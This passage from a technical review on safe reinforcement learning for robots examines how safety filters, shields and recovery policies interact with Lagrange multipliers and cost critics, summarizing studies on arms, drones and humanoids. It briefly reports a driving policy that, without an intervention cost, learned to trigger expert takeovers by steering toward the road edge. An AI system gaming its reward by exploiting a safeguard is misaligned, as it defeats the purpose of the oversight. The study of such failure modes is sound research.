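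If the filter is a layer of the policy, designers usually add the penalty to the policy's training loss instead of the reward. Earlier methods penalize the size of the constraint violation or the distance between the proposed and safe actions. Another method first updates the policy on the unsafe proposal with a penalty, then on the safe action. Markgraf and colleagues propose their own remedy, which is closer to the reward penalty used when the filter is part of the environment. Making the filter a policy layer requires a differentiable filter and more computation, while any existing algorithm works unchanged with the filter in the environment.

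Aliasing is more severe with a recovery policy than with a projection filter, because every rejected proposal in a given state leads to the same action. If the recovery policy were built into the task policy as a layer, the derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposed action would be zero for rejected proposals. The distance between the proposed action and the recovery action is also a poor basis for a penalty, because a recovery may require a violent movement that the task policy should not copy in normal operation. A safety critic's risk estimate may be a better basis, since it can distinguish a slightly risky proposal from a very risky one even when the robot executes neither. A Lagrangian learner that penalizes predicted risk already uses this information.

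## What happens to the cost estimate and the multiplier when violations are intercepted?

A good safeguard removes violations from the data that a Lagrangian learner uses to set its multiplier. If the designer counts only the violations that still happen, the multiplier can fall to zero while the task policy remains dangerous.

The cost critic is biased in the same way. Suppose a robot is two steps from a wall, the task policy always keeps driving toward it, and the safeguard stops the robot 95 times out of 100. Without the safeguard, the task policy would certainly collide, so its risk is 1. A critic that averages the recorded outcomes learns a risk of 0.05, which is correct only for the mixed policy (task policy plus safeguard) that produced the data. Daneshmand and colleagues note that PPO's reward critic likewise estimates the value of the mixed policy.

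An off-policy critic can in principle avoid this bias if its target assumes that the task policy chooses the next action, as in SQRL's implementation. Recovery RL's target instead assumes that the mixed policy chooses it. However, to estimate the task policy's risk, the critic must estimate the risk of actions that the safeguard prevents. The only evidence about those actions comes from the safeguard's failures and from earlier data, such as the deliberate violations that Recovery RL keeps in its buffer throughout training.

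### How the multiplier falls

Suppose the task policy alone would crash in 40 percent of episodes, the safeguard prevents 95 percent of these crashes, and the budget is 5 percent. The robot then crashes in $0.4\times0.05=2$ percent of episodes. This is below the budget, so with a step size of 0.1 the multiplier falls by an average of $0.1\times(0.05-0.02)=0.003$ per episode. If it starts at 2, it reaches zero after about 670 episodes, and from then on the learner maximizes reward alone.

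The constraint cannot correct this later. Even a policy that would crash in every episode would crash in only 5 percent of them with the safeguard, which is still within the budget. In general, if the safeguard prevents a fraction $q$ of crashes, a budget $d$ allows the task policy a crash rate of up to

$$\frac{d}{1-q}.$$

To hold the task policy itself to 5 percent, the designer would have to set the budget at 0.25 percent, or one crash in 400 episodes. Measuring such a low rate takes thousands of episodes, and $q$ changes as the policy learns.

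A multiplier of zero is correct for the problem as the designer has stated it. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) derives this for its own Lagrangian, where the best multiplier is zero for any policy within the budget. If the safeguard stays on permanently and keeps working, the robot actually crashes in only 2 percent of episodes.

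The problem appears when someone removes the safeguard, or when the robot moves to a place where the safeguard works less well. Without the safeguard, the crash rate jumps to 40 percent and the multiplier has to rise again from zero. It rises by $0.1\times(0.4-0.05)=0.035$ per episode, so it takes 57 episodes to get back to 2. The robot crashes about 23 times in those episodes, so the safeguard has only postponed the crashes that raise the multiplier.

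The reward can prevent this outcome if takeovers slow the robot down, because the task policy then earns more by avoiding them. This is probably why Recovery RL's maze robot needed few interventions by the end of training, even though it was trained without a multiplier. But if the safeguard is better at the task than the task policy, the reward encourages the policy to trigger it.

No study appears to have recorded the multiplier while a safeguard was intercepting violations, so its decay is derived from the update rule, not measured. The decay is caused by a gap between the crash rate with the safeguard on and the task policy's own crash rate, and this gap does occur in practice. In one set of SafeExplorer runs, the simulated Go1 averaged 911 falls over 16 million steps. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so this is at most about 0.06 falls per episode. When Daneshmand and colleagues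 switched the recovery policy off for testing late in training, the robot fell 0.39 times per episode. SafeExplorer has no multiplier, but if it had used one with a budget of 0.05 falls per episode, the cost signal would have been close to the budget while the task policy's own fall rate was almost eight times the budget.

### Choosing what to charge

The designer can charge for something other than executed violations.

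| Cost signal | What it estimates | When it misleads | Policy it tends to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed violations | Risk of the mixed policy | Someone later removes or weakens the safeguard | Safe only with the safeguard |
| Interventions | How often the task policy triggers the safeguard | The safeguard is overly cautious or raises false alarms | Able to run alone if the trigger is accurate, otherwise timid |
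| Size of the correction | Distance between proposed and executed actions | A tiny correction prevents a serious crash, or a large one prevents a minor problem | Close to what the safeguard permits |
| Predicted cost of the proposed action | Risk of executing the proposal | The critic misjudges actions that the robot never executes | As safe as the critic is accurate |

In the example, assigning a cost of 1 to each episode with an intervention gives a cost signal of 40 percent, assuming the safeguard intervenes only when a crash is coming. The multiplier then rises by 0.035 per episode until the task policy triggers the safeguard less often.

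Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, turn this into a guarantee. Their method, CISR, lets an automatic teacher choose among several reset controllers, each of which moves the learner to a safe state when it enters a trigger state. The learner has one budget for violations, $\kappa_i$, and another for interventions, $\tau_i$. If the original problem allows a violation rate of $\kappa$, every policy that meets both budgets is also safe enough without the teacher, provided that

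$$\tau_i+\kappa_i\le\kappa .$$

An episode with the teacher and one without it are identical until the first intervention. Without the teacher, the robot can therefore fail only if it enters a state where the teacher would have intervened, or if it fails in a way the teacher would not have prevented. The probability of failure is at most the sum of the probabilities of these two events. A designer who accepts a 5 percent chance of failure could allow 1 percent for violations and 4 percent for interventions.

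The sum is an upper limit, and false alarms make it too high. If a safeguard intervenes needlessly in a quarter of safe episodes, even a perfectly safe policy has a measured cost of 25 percent, and the multiplier keeps rising by 0.02 per episode. The policy may avoid the false alarms by barely moving. If it cannot avoid them, the multiplier grows without limit.

In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) train a driving policy in a simulator, where an expert policy takes over when the learner's action is too improbable under the expert policy. A Lagrange multiplier limits the number of takeovers. If the expert rejects every action, they write, the multiplier becomes large and damages the training. They give no measurements of the multiplier.

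When they removed the intervention cost, the learner earned a high reward by making the expert take over, because the expert drove well. It learned to steer straight for the edge of the road, and in tests without the expert it never reached its destination. With the intervention cost, it succeeded in 85 percent of test episodes, about as often as the expert. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) reports the same behavior with a human in the expert's place.

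When Peng and colleagues replaced the trigger with a rule that intervened whenever the car came too close to another vehicle or the road's edge, success fell to 57 percent. They updated the multiplier using the method of *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), which makes the multiplier respond to the current excess and its rate of change as well as to the running total. Without this method, training was unstable and success was 67 percent.

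The size of each correction gives more detail than a count of interventions, but a budget on total correction size is a poor guide to accidents. Thirty corrections of 0.01 m/s add the same cost as one of 0.3 m/s, even if only the large one prevented a collision. The designer must also measure the cost before the safeguard acts, which Cirrincione and Fagiolini's code does not do.

SQRL updates its multiplier using predicted cost, which reflects danger rather than distance but depends on the assumptions made about later steps. If the critic's predictions assume that a recovery policy will take over when needed, as in Recovery RL, a task policy trained on them may avoid last-moment mistakes but still need the recovery policy to get it out of situations it created earlier.

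If the safeguard will stay on the robot, executed violations are the natural choice. SEditor uses them, and its safety editor remains part of the final controller. If the task policy must eventually run alone, interventions or predicted cost are better. The designer should then track executed violations separately to check whether the safeguard is working.

### SAILR: interventions as the end of the episode

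*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents SAILR, a method that penalizes interventions but does not use a Lagrange multiplier. It aims to keep the robot safe during training and produce a policy that can run without the safeguard.

SAILR needs a backup policy $\mu$ and an estimate $\bar Q(s,a)$ of the risk of taking action $a$ and then following $\mu$. The safeguard compares the proposed action with the backup policy's own action:

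$$\bar A(s,a)=\bar Q(s,a)-\bar Q(s,\mu).$$

SAILR intervenes if the proposed action's risk exceeds the backup action's by more than a threshold $\eta$. For example, if the proposed action has a risk of 0.30 and the backup action 0.28, the difference is 0.02, and a threshold of 0.05 allows the proposal. A safeguard that rejects every action with a risk above 0.15 would intervene here, although the backup is hardly safer.

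When the safeguard intervenes, the backup policy takes control of the robot, but the learner's record of the episode ends there, with the proposed action and a reward of −1. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a violation stops further reward but adds no penalty, so an intervention is worse for the learner than a violation. Any standard algorithm can train on these records, and Wagener and colleagues use PPO.

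A fixed penalty is enough here because the safeguard always accepts at least one action. The action with the lowest estimated risk is never riskier than the backup action, so its estimated risk minus the backup's is zero or less. A policy that sometimes proposes rejected actions would do better by always proposing accepted ones, because it would avoid the −1 penalty and could continue to collect rewards that are never negative. An optimal policy therefore never triggers the safeguard, however small the penalty.

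This argument fails if the trigger depends on the state alone, because no action can prevent the takeover once the robot is in a trigger state. A policy might then collect more reward on the way to such a state than the penalty takes away, so the size of the penalty matters again.

### What SAILR guarantees

For a penalty of size $p$, two of the paper's results combine into the following limits on the final policy $\hat\pi$ when it runs without the safeguard:

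$$J_c(\hat\pi)\le \bar Q(s_0,\mu)+\frac{\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\varepsilon}{p},$$

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\Big(p+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)P(\pi^*)+\varepsilon .$$

In the safety limit, $\bar Q(s_0,\mu)$ is the estimated risk of following the backup policy from the start. The error $\sigma$ is the largest amount by which $\bar Q$ may fall below the risk implied by its own next-step estimates. The term $\varepsilon$ is the gap between the learner's return in the penalized problem and the best possible return.

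The performance limit compares the final policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi^*$, such as the best safe one. $P(\pi^*)$ is the discounted probability that $\pi^*$ would trigger the safeguard. An overly cautious safeguard makes this probability large, so $\hat\pi$ may earn much less reward than $\pi^*$.

If the risk estimate is accurate, the threshold is zero and learning is perfect, the final policy is as safe as the backup policy. The backup only has to be safe from the starting states, so braking may be enough for a robot that starts at rest.

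The guarantee weakens quickly under realistic conditions. With $\gamma=0.99$, a threshold of 0.05 adds $0.05/0.01=5$ to the limit, which makes it useless because a probability can't exceed 1. To add no more than 1 percentage point, $\sigma+\eta$ must be at most 0.0001. Imperfect learning also raises the limit. The return can be as high as 100, so a learner within half a percent of the best return may have $\varepsilon=0.5$, which adds 50 percentage points with the paper's penalty of 1.

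A penalty of 100 would reduce those 50 points to half a point if the learner still came as close to the best return. The factor in the performance limit would rise only from 101 to 200. However, large penalties can make learning harder and increase $\varepsilon$. Wagener and colleagues' theory therefore explains why the design can work, but tests are still needed to show whether a particular trained policy is safe.

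### What SAILR showed in simulation

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. A point robot earned reward for moving fast along a circle but had to stay in an area smaller than the circle. A two-legged half-cheetah earned reward for running but had to keep one of its links within a height range. They compared SAILR with constrained policy optimization, with a Lagrangian learner, and with the same learner plus a conservative safety critic that filtered its actions.

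On the point robot, SAILR had fewer violations in training than all three, and its final policies were safer and earned more reward. On the half-cheetah, it had orders of magnitude fewer training violations than the others, and its final performance was similar to that of constrained policy optimization. SAILR had an advantage in this comparison because it started with a backup policy and, in most versions, a model of the robot. Still, the results for the filtered Lagrangian learner show that adding a safeguard to a multiplier does not guarantee few violations if the safeguard has to learn from scratch.

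The half-cheetah experiment also shows that training without violations does not guarantee a safe policy. One version of SAILR, which used a simple rule to predict the link's height one step ahead, had no violations during training, but its final policy was consistently unsafe without the safeguard. Versions that planned several steps ahead produced policies that were also safe on their own. Wagener and colleagues suspect that the simple rule sometimes rejected every available action, so the policy could not learn to avoid interventions.

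### Dependence on the safeguard

Penalizing interventions does not always stop an agent from depending on them. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a deep Q-learning agent on a two-player version of the game Snake. Their shield calculated the probability of a collision within the next few moves and blocked actions that were much riskier than the best available one. Shielded agents performed better during training in every experiment, but in most, their final policies were less safe without the shield than policies trained without one.

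The agent received no negative reward for blocked actions, so Könighofer and colleagues also tested shields that gave one each time they blocked an action. The final policies were still mostly less safe, and the researchers conclude that an agent trained with a shield also needs it afterward. This does not contradict SAILR's guarantee, which applies when the learner is almost optimal and each intervention ends the episode.

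Daneshmand and colleagues tested their own versions of Recovery RL and of Yang, Zhang and colleagues' method on simulated legged robots. The two versions differ only in that the second adds a fixed penalty when the recovery policy takes over. With the recovery policy switched off after training, the penalty raised the average reward on HalfCheetah from 2,341 to 4,756 but lowered it on the Go1 from 1,926 to 126. In both versions the robot's state triggers the takeover, so the learned policy cannot avoid the penalty once the robot has left the safe region. This may explain the poor result on the Go1, where staying inside the region is harder.

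### Removing the safeguard gradually

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, got a better result by gradually removing the shield. They used simulated tasks with discrete states and actions, rare rewards, and an agent that could observe only part of its situation. The shield had information about which transitions were possible, but not their probabilities. With the shield, the agent learned faster because it did not waste time on dead ends, and it kept its better performance during the removal.

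Carr and colleagues recommend this mainly for shields that are too cautious, in settings where an occasional violation is unfortunate but not critical. Their experiments, like the Snake experiments, use tasks far simpler than controlling a physical robot.

SafeExplorer grows its safe region during training, which is a partial form of gradual removal for continuous control. On the simulated Ant, a region fixed at a quarter of its final size led to 4 falls over all of training, but a reward of only 990. Starting at the full size led to 25,700 falls and a reward of 469, while growing the region gradually led to 866 falls and a reward of 2,698. The schedule mattered less on the Go1, where a region fixed at half the final size gave a similar reward with fewer falls. On hardware, the closest example is Hu and colleagues' small humanoid, which learned best when the supporting arm came down gradually.

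Gradual removal should also restore the multiplier's signal, although none of these studies tested this. In the earlier example, switching the safeguard off in a fraction $f$ of episodes raises the measured crash rate to

$$0.02\,(1-f)+0.40\,f .$$

This exceeds the 5 percent budget once $f$ is above about 8 percent, and the multiplier then starts to rise. A designer could instead update the multiplier only from the episodes without the safeguard, which measure the task policy's own crash rate of 40 percent. Daneshmand and colleagues ran five such test episodes after every fourth policy update, but only to measure how much their policies relied on the recovery policy. On a heavy robot, these episodes would have to run in a simulator, and the multiplier would then depend on how accurately the simulator reproduces crashes.

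## What has been measured on robot arms, drones and humanoids?

Many robot studies train a policy entirely in simulation, then test it on a physical robot. Such tests show whether the finished policy works, but not how often the robot would have been in danger while learning. In two 2026 studies of robot arms, SEVI and Failure-Aware RL, the task policy learned on the physical robot, as in the da Vinci and Minitaur experiments. The drone and humanoid policies below learned in simulation, like the walking policies for the G1. None of these robots learned under an adaptive Lagrange multiplier, so the results mainly concern safeguards.

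### SEVI: learning to plug in a USB connector

Shithil and Liu trained a Franka Research 3 arm to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot on a motherboard. The robot used two cameras and force measurements at its gripper and chose an action ten times a second for up to 12 seconds. Pressing too hard or entering a forbidden area of the motherboard counted as an unsafe event.

The task policy started with 50 successful demonstrations and learned off-policy, with no cost term in its objective. The recovery policy was trained beforehand on 200 human demonstrations to favor actions with low predicted risk while staying close to the demonstrated movements.

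SEVI's safety critic returns four numbers for each proposed action, from which it calculates a risk and an uncertainty:

$$\hat Q_{\text{risk}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{epi}}=\frac{\beta}{\nu\,(\alpha-1)} .$$

Here $m$ is the best estimate of the risk on a log-odds scale, $\nu$ measures how much evidence supports that estimate, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how much the training targets vary. The recovery policy takes over if the risk reaches 0.65 or the uncertainty reaches 0.45. Suppose $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ and $m=-1$, which gives a risk of 0.27. With strong evidence ($\nu=10$), the uncertainty is 0.1 and the robot executes the action. With weak evidence ($\nu=1$), the uncertainty is 1 and the recovery policy takes over, although the estimated risk is the same.

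Shithil and Liu chose both thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed attempts and kept them fixed during training. Varying both by 20 percent changed the final success rate by less than 5 percent.

The researchers trained each method on the robot in three separate three-hour sessions. They counted unsafe events throughout each session, then tested the final policy in 50 attempts. SERL, the first method in the table, is the learner that SEVI uses, run here without a safeguard. SAC stands for soft actor-critic.

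| Method | Takeover trigger | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SERL | None | 56 ± 7 | 0.71 |
| SAC | None | 49 ± 4 | 0.61 |
| SAC with a constraint penalty | None | 37 ± 6 | 0.70 |
| SQRL-style recovery | Risk | 35 ± 3 | 0.68 |
| SEVI without uncertainty | Risk | 32 ± 5 | 0.66 |
| SEVI | Risk or uncertainty | 15 ± 4 | 0.83 |

SEVI had 57 percent fewer unsafe events than SQRL-style recovery, which used the same recovery policy. When it triggered recovery on risk alone, SEVI's critic did little better than the SQRL-style critic, so most of the improvement came from the uncertainty trigger. The trigger also helped with two kinds of recovery, backing out of an unintended contact and getting free when stuck. The arm still had an unsafe event about every 12 minutes.

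The constraint penalty involved no takeovers and reduced unsafe events almost as much as the two risk-only safeguards did. But the experiment did not test an adaptive multiplier. The paper cites constrained policy optimization for this baseline, yet describes it as SAC with an added penalty term and concludes that fixed penalties are insufficient. Shithil and Liu also did not combine a penalty with a safeguard. Their "SQRL-style" baseline uses SQRL's type of critic but not its action mask, and the paper mentions no multiplier for it.

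The session counts exclude failures recorded beforehand to train the critic and set its thresholds. SEVI had a smaller advantage over SQRL-style recovery in two simulated tasks. It had 30 percent fewer unsafe events when removing a block from a stack and 13 percent fewer when placing a nut on a peg.

### Failure-Aware RL: improving a policy that already works

Li and colleagues fine-tuned policies on a Franka Emika Panda arm that could already do their tasks fairly well. The arm had to push a fragile object around a wall, push an object while a person moved a decorative flower into its path, and kick a ball across uneven turf without sending it out of bounds. Training lasted 50 episodes per task, with about five decisions a second.

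Before each action, a learned model of the task predicts the next $H$ steps under the task policy and adds up the predicted violations:

$$C_H=\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,i-t}\,\hat c_i .$$

If the total exceeds a limit, the recovery policy acts instead. People first spent 30 to 60 minutes per task guiding the robot through successful attempts, recoveries and deliberate failures.

Failure-Aware RL reduced failures during training on the robot by an average of 73.1 percent compared with the same learner without a safeguard. It counts each time step spent in failure, so longer failures add more to the total. SEVI counts a continuous failure as one event, so the two sets of counts are not comparable.

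Li and colleagues also report an 11.3 percent improvement in performance, which their table of returns shows is the average gain over the method's own starting point. By the same calculation, the unprotected learner improved by 15.0 percent, although it started lower on all three tasks. The returns vary too much to tell which method learned faster. Still, the robot kept improving while the safeguard prevented most failures.

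The method may limit that improvement because it uses PPO and stores the executed recovery actions as if the task policy had chosen them. This severely harmed learning in Daneshmand and colleagues' simulations, but fifty episodes starting from a good policy may be too few to reveal the problem.

In four simulated tasks, failures fell by an average of 43.6 percent. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same starting policies with PPO-Lagrangian, without a safeguard. On a pushing task, PPO-Lagrangian's average return was 421, compared with 4,594 for Failure-Aware RL. Li and colleagues suspect that the constrained objective moved the policy away from what it had learned in pretraining. The comparison covers only returns, so it doesn't show whether the Lagrange multiplier reduced failures.

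### Drones: a filter during training or only in flight

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) used a predictive safety filter to train policies for the Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor. They did all the training in a simulation of the drone and its onboard software, then tested the finished policies on the real drone, which had to follow a figure-eight that extended beyond its position limits. The filter was active in every test flight, including those of policies trained without it.

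The three filtered versions also lost reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction. The weight in the table multiplies this penalty.

| Training method | Simulated training steps with a violation | Return in real flight (maximum 375) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No filter, no penalty | 47.7% | 263.5 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 14.3% | 311.7 |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 11.9% | 314.2 |
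| Filter, correction weight 1 | 6.3% | 316.1 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 2.7% | 305.5 |

The policy trained without a filter or penalty flew badly because it had never learned how the filter would change its commands. A simple penalty for violations removed most of this disadvantage. Training with the filter improved the flight return by at most another 1.4 percent, so its main benefit was fewer violations during training.

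The violation rate fell as the penalty on corrections increased, although the filter stayed the same. In a separate simulation with a very accurate model, about 0.2 percent of training steps had a violation at every penalty weight. Training for the real flights added noise and random changes to the dynamics. The filter also allowed for a model error of only 0.0515, although the largest measured error was 0.1267. When the filter is less reliable, how often the policy proposes unsafe actions matters more. The size of this effect is uncertain because the violation rates varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations about as large as the averages.

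Policies trained with a higher penalty weight also depended less on the filter. In the simulation with the accurate model, removing the filter after training cut the average return from 214 to 31 at a weight of 1 but left it at 211 at a weight of 10. Without the filter, all the policies violated the limits, though higher weights led to fewer violations.

In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) added a barrier filter only after training. Their drone learned to avoid obstacles in simulation, with a reward penalty for breaking the barrier condition. In simulated tests, the filter changed 13 percent of commands. It raised the success rate from 94 to 100 percent at 5 m/s and from 52 to 75 percent at 7 m/s, where inertia leaves less room for late corrections.

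On the physical drone, the researchers flew ten trials at each of three speeds in four indoor obstacle courses. They report one failure at 5 m/s and three at 7 m/s, all in the two most cluttered courses. They did not fly the same courses without the filter, so its contribution on hardware is unknown.

### A humanoid that exceeds its own torque limits

In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) tested a barrier filter on a Unitree H1 humanoid. The walking policy came from Constraints as Terminations, a safe reinforcement learning method that randomly ends training episodes when the robot violates a constraint, so that violations reduce the policy's future reward. This method has no Lagrange multiplier. The policy learned with PPO before the hardware tests and did not learn on the robot.

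In runs of about one minute on the real robot at a commanded speed of zero, the filter reduced violations from 10.04 to 0.80 per second. The researchers tested one version of the filter that stays close to the policy's torques and another that stays close to the accelerations those torques would produce.

| Limit | Policy alone | Filter, torque version | Filter, acceleration version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
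| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total per second | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

Almost all of the reduction is in torque violations. The policy had trained with torque limits but still exceeded them about nine times a second on the robot and three times a second in simulation. A filter can enforce this limit directly because it calculates the torque command. Capping the command might have worked about as well for torque, though not for the other limits.

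Joint speed is harder to control because it depends on how the robot responds. The policy had not trained with a speed limit, and the filter reduced speed violations only slightly in one version and increased them in the other. The mass in the robot's official model differed from its real mass by more than 8 kg. The filter estimates such errors and outside forces as the robot moves, but the estimate lags when a foot hits the ground. Muraccioli and colleagues prove that the speed can exceed its limit by an amount proportional to the remaining acceleration error, much like the overshoot on the sloping floor in the earlier wall example.

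The joint-limit filter does not keep the robot balanced either, so it is not enough if the designer mainly wants to prevent falls. In a simulated test at high speed, every run without the filter ended because a joint exceeded a limit or parts of the robot collided. With the torque version of the filter, every run ended in a fall, after a median of 3.1 seconds compared with 2.6 without it.

Muraccioli and colleagues also tested the filter on a Kinova Gen3 arm, using an existing policy trained without constraints. From an unfamiliar starting position, the policy exceeded a joint limit and triggered an automatic shutdown. With the filter, the arm stayed within its limits.

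### How many violations should remain?

A safeguard prevents a violation only if it detects the danger and its response then works. If recovery succeeds equally often for every detected danger, the number of violations that remain is

$$\text{residual rate}=\text{unsafe proposals}\times\big(1-\text{detection rate}\times\text{recovery success}\big).$$

On the USB task, SEVI's critic detected 82 percent of unsafe trajectories in familiar conditions, but only 57 percent with new objects in view and a different cable layout. Shithil and Liu do not report how often recovery succeeded, so the following calculation assumes a 90 percent success rate.

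| For every 100 unsafe proposals | Familiar conditions | Shifted conditions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Missed by the critic | 18 | 43 |
| Detected, but recovery fails | 8 | 6 |
| Violations that remain | 26 | 49 |

Even if the recovery policy always worked, 18 violations would remain in one condition and 43 in the other, so the critic is the main problem in both. Halving the number of unsafe proposals would halve the remaining violations, however good the safeguard is.

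The session counts provide a rough check of the formula. SERL, which had no safeguard, had 56 unsafe events. Assuming that adding a safeguard does not change the number of unsafe proposals, the formula predicts $56\times0.262\approx15$ events for SEVI, which matches the measured count. For SEVI without uncertainty, which detected 52 percent of unsafe trajectories, it predicts 30 events, compared with 32 measured. For SQRL-style recovery, which detected 58 percent, it predicts 27, compared with 35 measured.

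The exact match for SEVI is partly luck, because the recovery success is assumed and a learner with a safeguard proposes different actions. The detection rates also describe whole trajectories, not single actions, so a warning counts as a detection even if it comes too late to help.

### Missed detections

SEVI's results give mixed support to the expectation that its uncertainty trigger helps most in unfamiliar situations. In familiar conditions, the full system detected 82 percent of unsafe trajectories, compared with 52 percent for the version without uncertainty. In shifted conditions, the figures were 57 and 54 percent, but the full system raised false alarms on only 9 percent of safe trajectories, compared with 36 percent for the other version. With the same risk threshold, an extra trigger cannot reduce alarms, so the two versions must also have differed in some other way. Shithil and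 Liu measured detection in shifted conditions separately from the training sessions, so those sessions did not test either version's protection under these shifts.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) measures uncertainty with several networks that each predict the result of an action. Strong disagreement between them suggests that the training data contain few similar situations. The filter then treats the result as a failure to avoid, even if the predicted state looks safe.

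Seo and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method for calibrating uncertainty. They calculate the uncertainty in recordings kept out of training and choose a threshold so that, in most of these recordings, the uncertainty stays below it nearly all the time. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but does not guarantee that the filter will detect any particular share of dangerous situations.

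In a simulated task where an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack, 41 percent of attempts failed without a filter, 30 percent with a filter that ignored uncertainty, and 20 percent with one that accounted for it. But the share of filtered actions rose from 7 to 38 percent, and the share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 1 to 8 percent. Filtering so many actions during training would also leave the learner with less data from its own actions.

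Seo and colleagues then tested their filter on a physical Franka arm playing Jenga. They trained it on 720 recordings, 90 of them failures. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, the uncertainty-aware filter prevented more failures than the one that ignored uncertainty. They did not train a task policy on the robot in this test.

A learned model can assign high confidence to wrong predictions, even in familiar situations. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that compares each prediction with what the robot then observes and becomes more conservative as the errors grow. This helps more when errors build up gradually than when the first large error causes an accident.

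Contact makes prediction especially difficult. A robot's dynamics change abruptly when it touches, sticks to or slides along a surface, as Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*. A single smooth barrier function often does not stay valid across these changes. The USB task involves several of them within a few seconds.

Limited sensors can have the same effect as a poor critic. Zhang, Lei and colleagues also tested their drone in simulation among dense moving obstacles, where it succeeded in 64 percent of trials. It failed mainly when obstacles approached from outside the camera's view, where the filter had no data on them.

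### Late takeover

On average, SEVI raised its alarm 26 percent of the way through the maximum episode length, or about three seconds into a USB attempt. This figure does not measure the time left before the failure, which determines whether recovery is possible.

*Bresa* (Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani, 2025) addresses the delay between decisions. A simulated arm had to push a peg through a maze by touch without exceeding 30 newtons of contact force. Each decision moves the peg by up to 3 cm, which a controller carries out in many small steps. In an ordinary design, the safety critic checks the movement only once, before it begins. If the peg is already touching a wall and the arm behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per meter, a target 3 cm beyond the wall's surface produces a force of $1{,}000\times0.03=30$ newtons, so a single bad decision can bring the force to the limit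 before the next check.

Bresa's critic checks every small step and can stop the movement partway, after which the recovery policy chooses the next movement. The learner then stores the distance the peg actually moved, not the intended distance. The critic's training data must also include many small movements, or the critic will evaluate them poorly.

Over 12 simulated training runs of 500 episodes each, Bresa averaged 166 violations and 82 successes per run, while the researchers' earlier method, SRL-VIC, averaged 271 violations and 11 successes. Faster checks helped a great deal, but a third of Bresa's training episodes still ended in a violation.

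The researchers trained the best of these policies for longer in simulation and then ran it on a physical Franka arm without further learning. The policy completed all 10 runs without a violation, including runs with added obstacles and a person pushing the arm with a stick. But 10 runs are weak evidence of safety, because a policy that violates the limit in a quarter of its runs would still complete 10 without a violation about 6 percent of the time.

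### Failed recovery and repeated switching

In Failure-Aware RL's four simulated tasks, replacing the learned recovery policy with a planner increased total failures by 28 percent. Replacing the predictive model with a critic like Recovery RL's increased them by 31 percent, so detection and recovery mattered about equally in these tasks.

In simulation on uneven ground, the H1's barrier filter failed to find a command that met all its conditions about 5 percent of the time with the torque version and 11 percent with the acceleration version. When this happened, the robot either damped its joints or used the policy's own command with capped torque. It kept walking for about as long with either fallback.

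Few hardware studies measure recovery separately from detection. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) measures it in a simulated manipulation task by recording how much the estimated safety of the robot's state improves after each intervention. On a real robot, researchers could also log each takeover and whether a violation followed, which would replace the assumed 90 percent with a measurement.

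Repeated switching makes imperfect recovery more dangerous. SEVI returns control as soon as the task policy's proposal passes both checks, so the arm may soon be in the same danger again. If each recovery independently has a 90 percent chance of success, the chance that five in a row succeed is $0.9^5\approx59$ percent.

Shithil and Liu observed such switching early in training and found that interventions became less frequent as the policy improved. They list better switching rules as future work. One candidate is Yang, Zhang and colleagues' rule for quadrupeds, which returns control only if the robot is predicted to stay safe for several steps. That prediction requires a model, which is much harder to build for a plug scraping against a metal socket.

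## Can a safeguard make the Lagrange multiplier unnecessary?

The robot arms, drones and humanoids in the previous section had no adaptive Lagrange multiplier, but their safeguards still prevented many violations. This suggests a simpler design where the safeguard handles safety and the task policy maximizes only reward. A theorem supports this design for events that must never happen, if the safeguard is perfect. Real safeguards are imperfect, and some costs involve nothing that a safeguard can intercept.

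### The case for separating safety from the task

A Lagrangian learner trains one policy to both increase reward and reduce cost. When these goals conflict, an update toward one partly undoes an update toward the other, and the balance between them keeps shifting as the multiplier changes. Oh and colleagues prove that a robot with a perfect safety filter can avoid this conflict without giving up any reward in the long run.

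They require the probability of failure to be exactly zero. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. An action is safe if the robot is certain to be in $\Omega^*$ afterward, and $\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ contains all safe actions in state $s$. A filter $\phi$ is perfect if, everywhere in $\Omega^*$,

- it returns a safe action, whatever the task policy proposes, and
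- it leaves every safe action unchanged.

In the earlier wall example, the robot needs 0.125 m to stop. A perfect filter would let it keep its speed until it is almost 0.125 m from the wall, then brake as hard as possible. The barrier filter with $\alpha=2$ would start to slow the robot at 0.25 m. This keeps the robot safe but blocks some safe actions, so the filter is not perfect.

The theorem has three parts:

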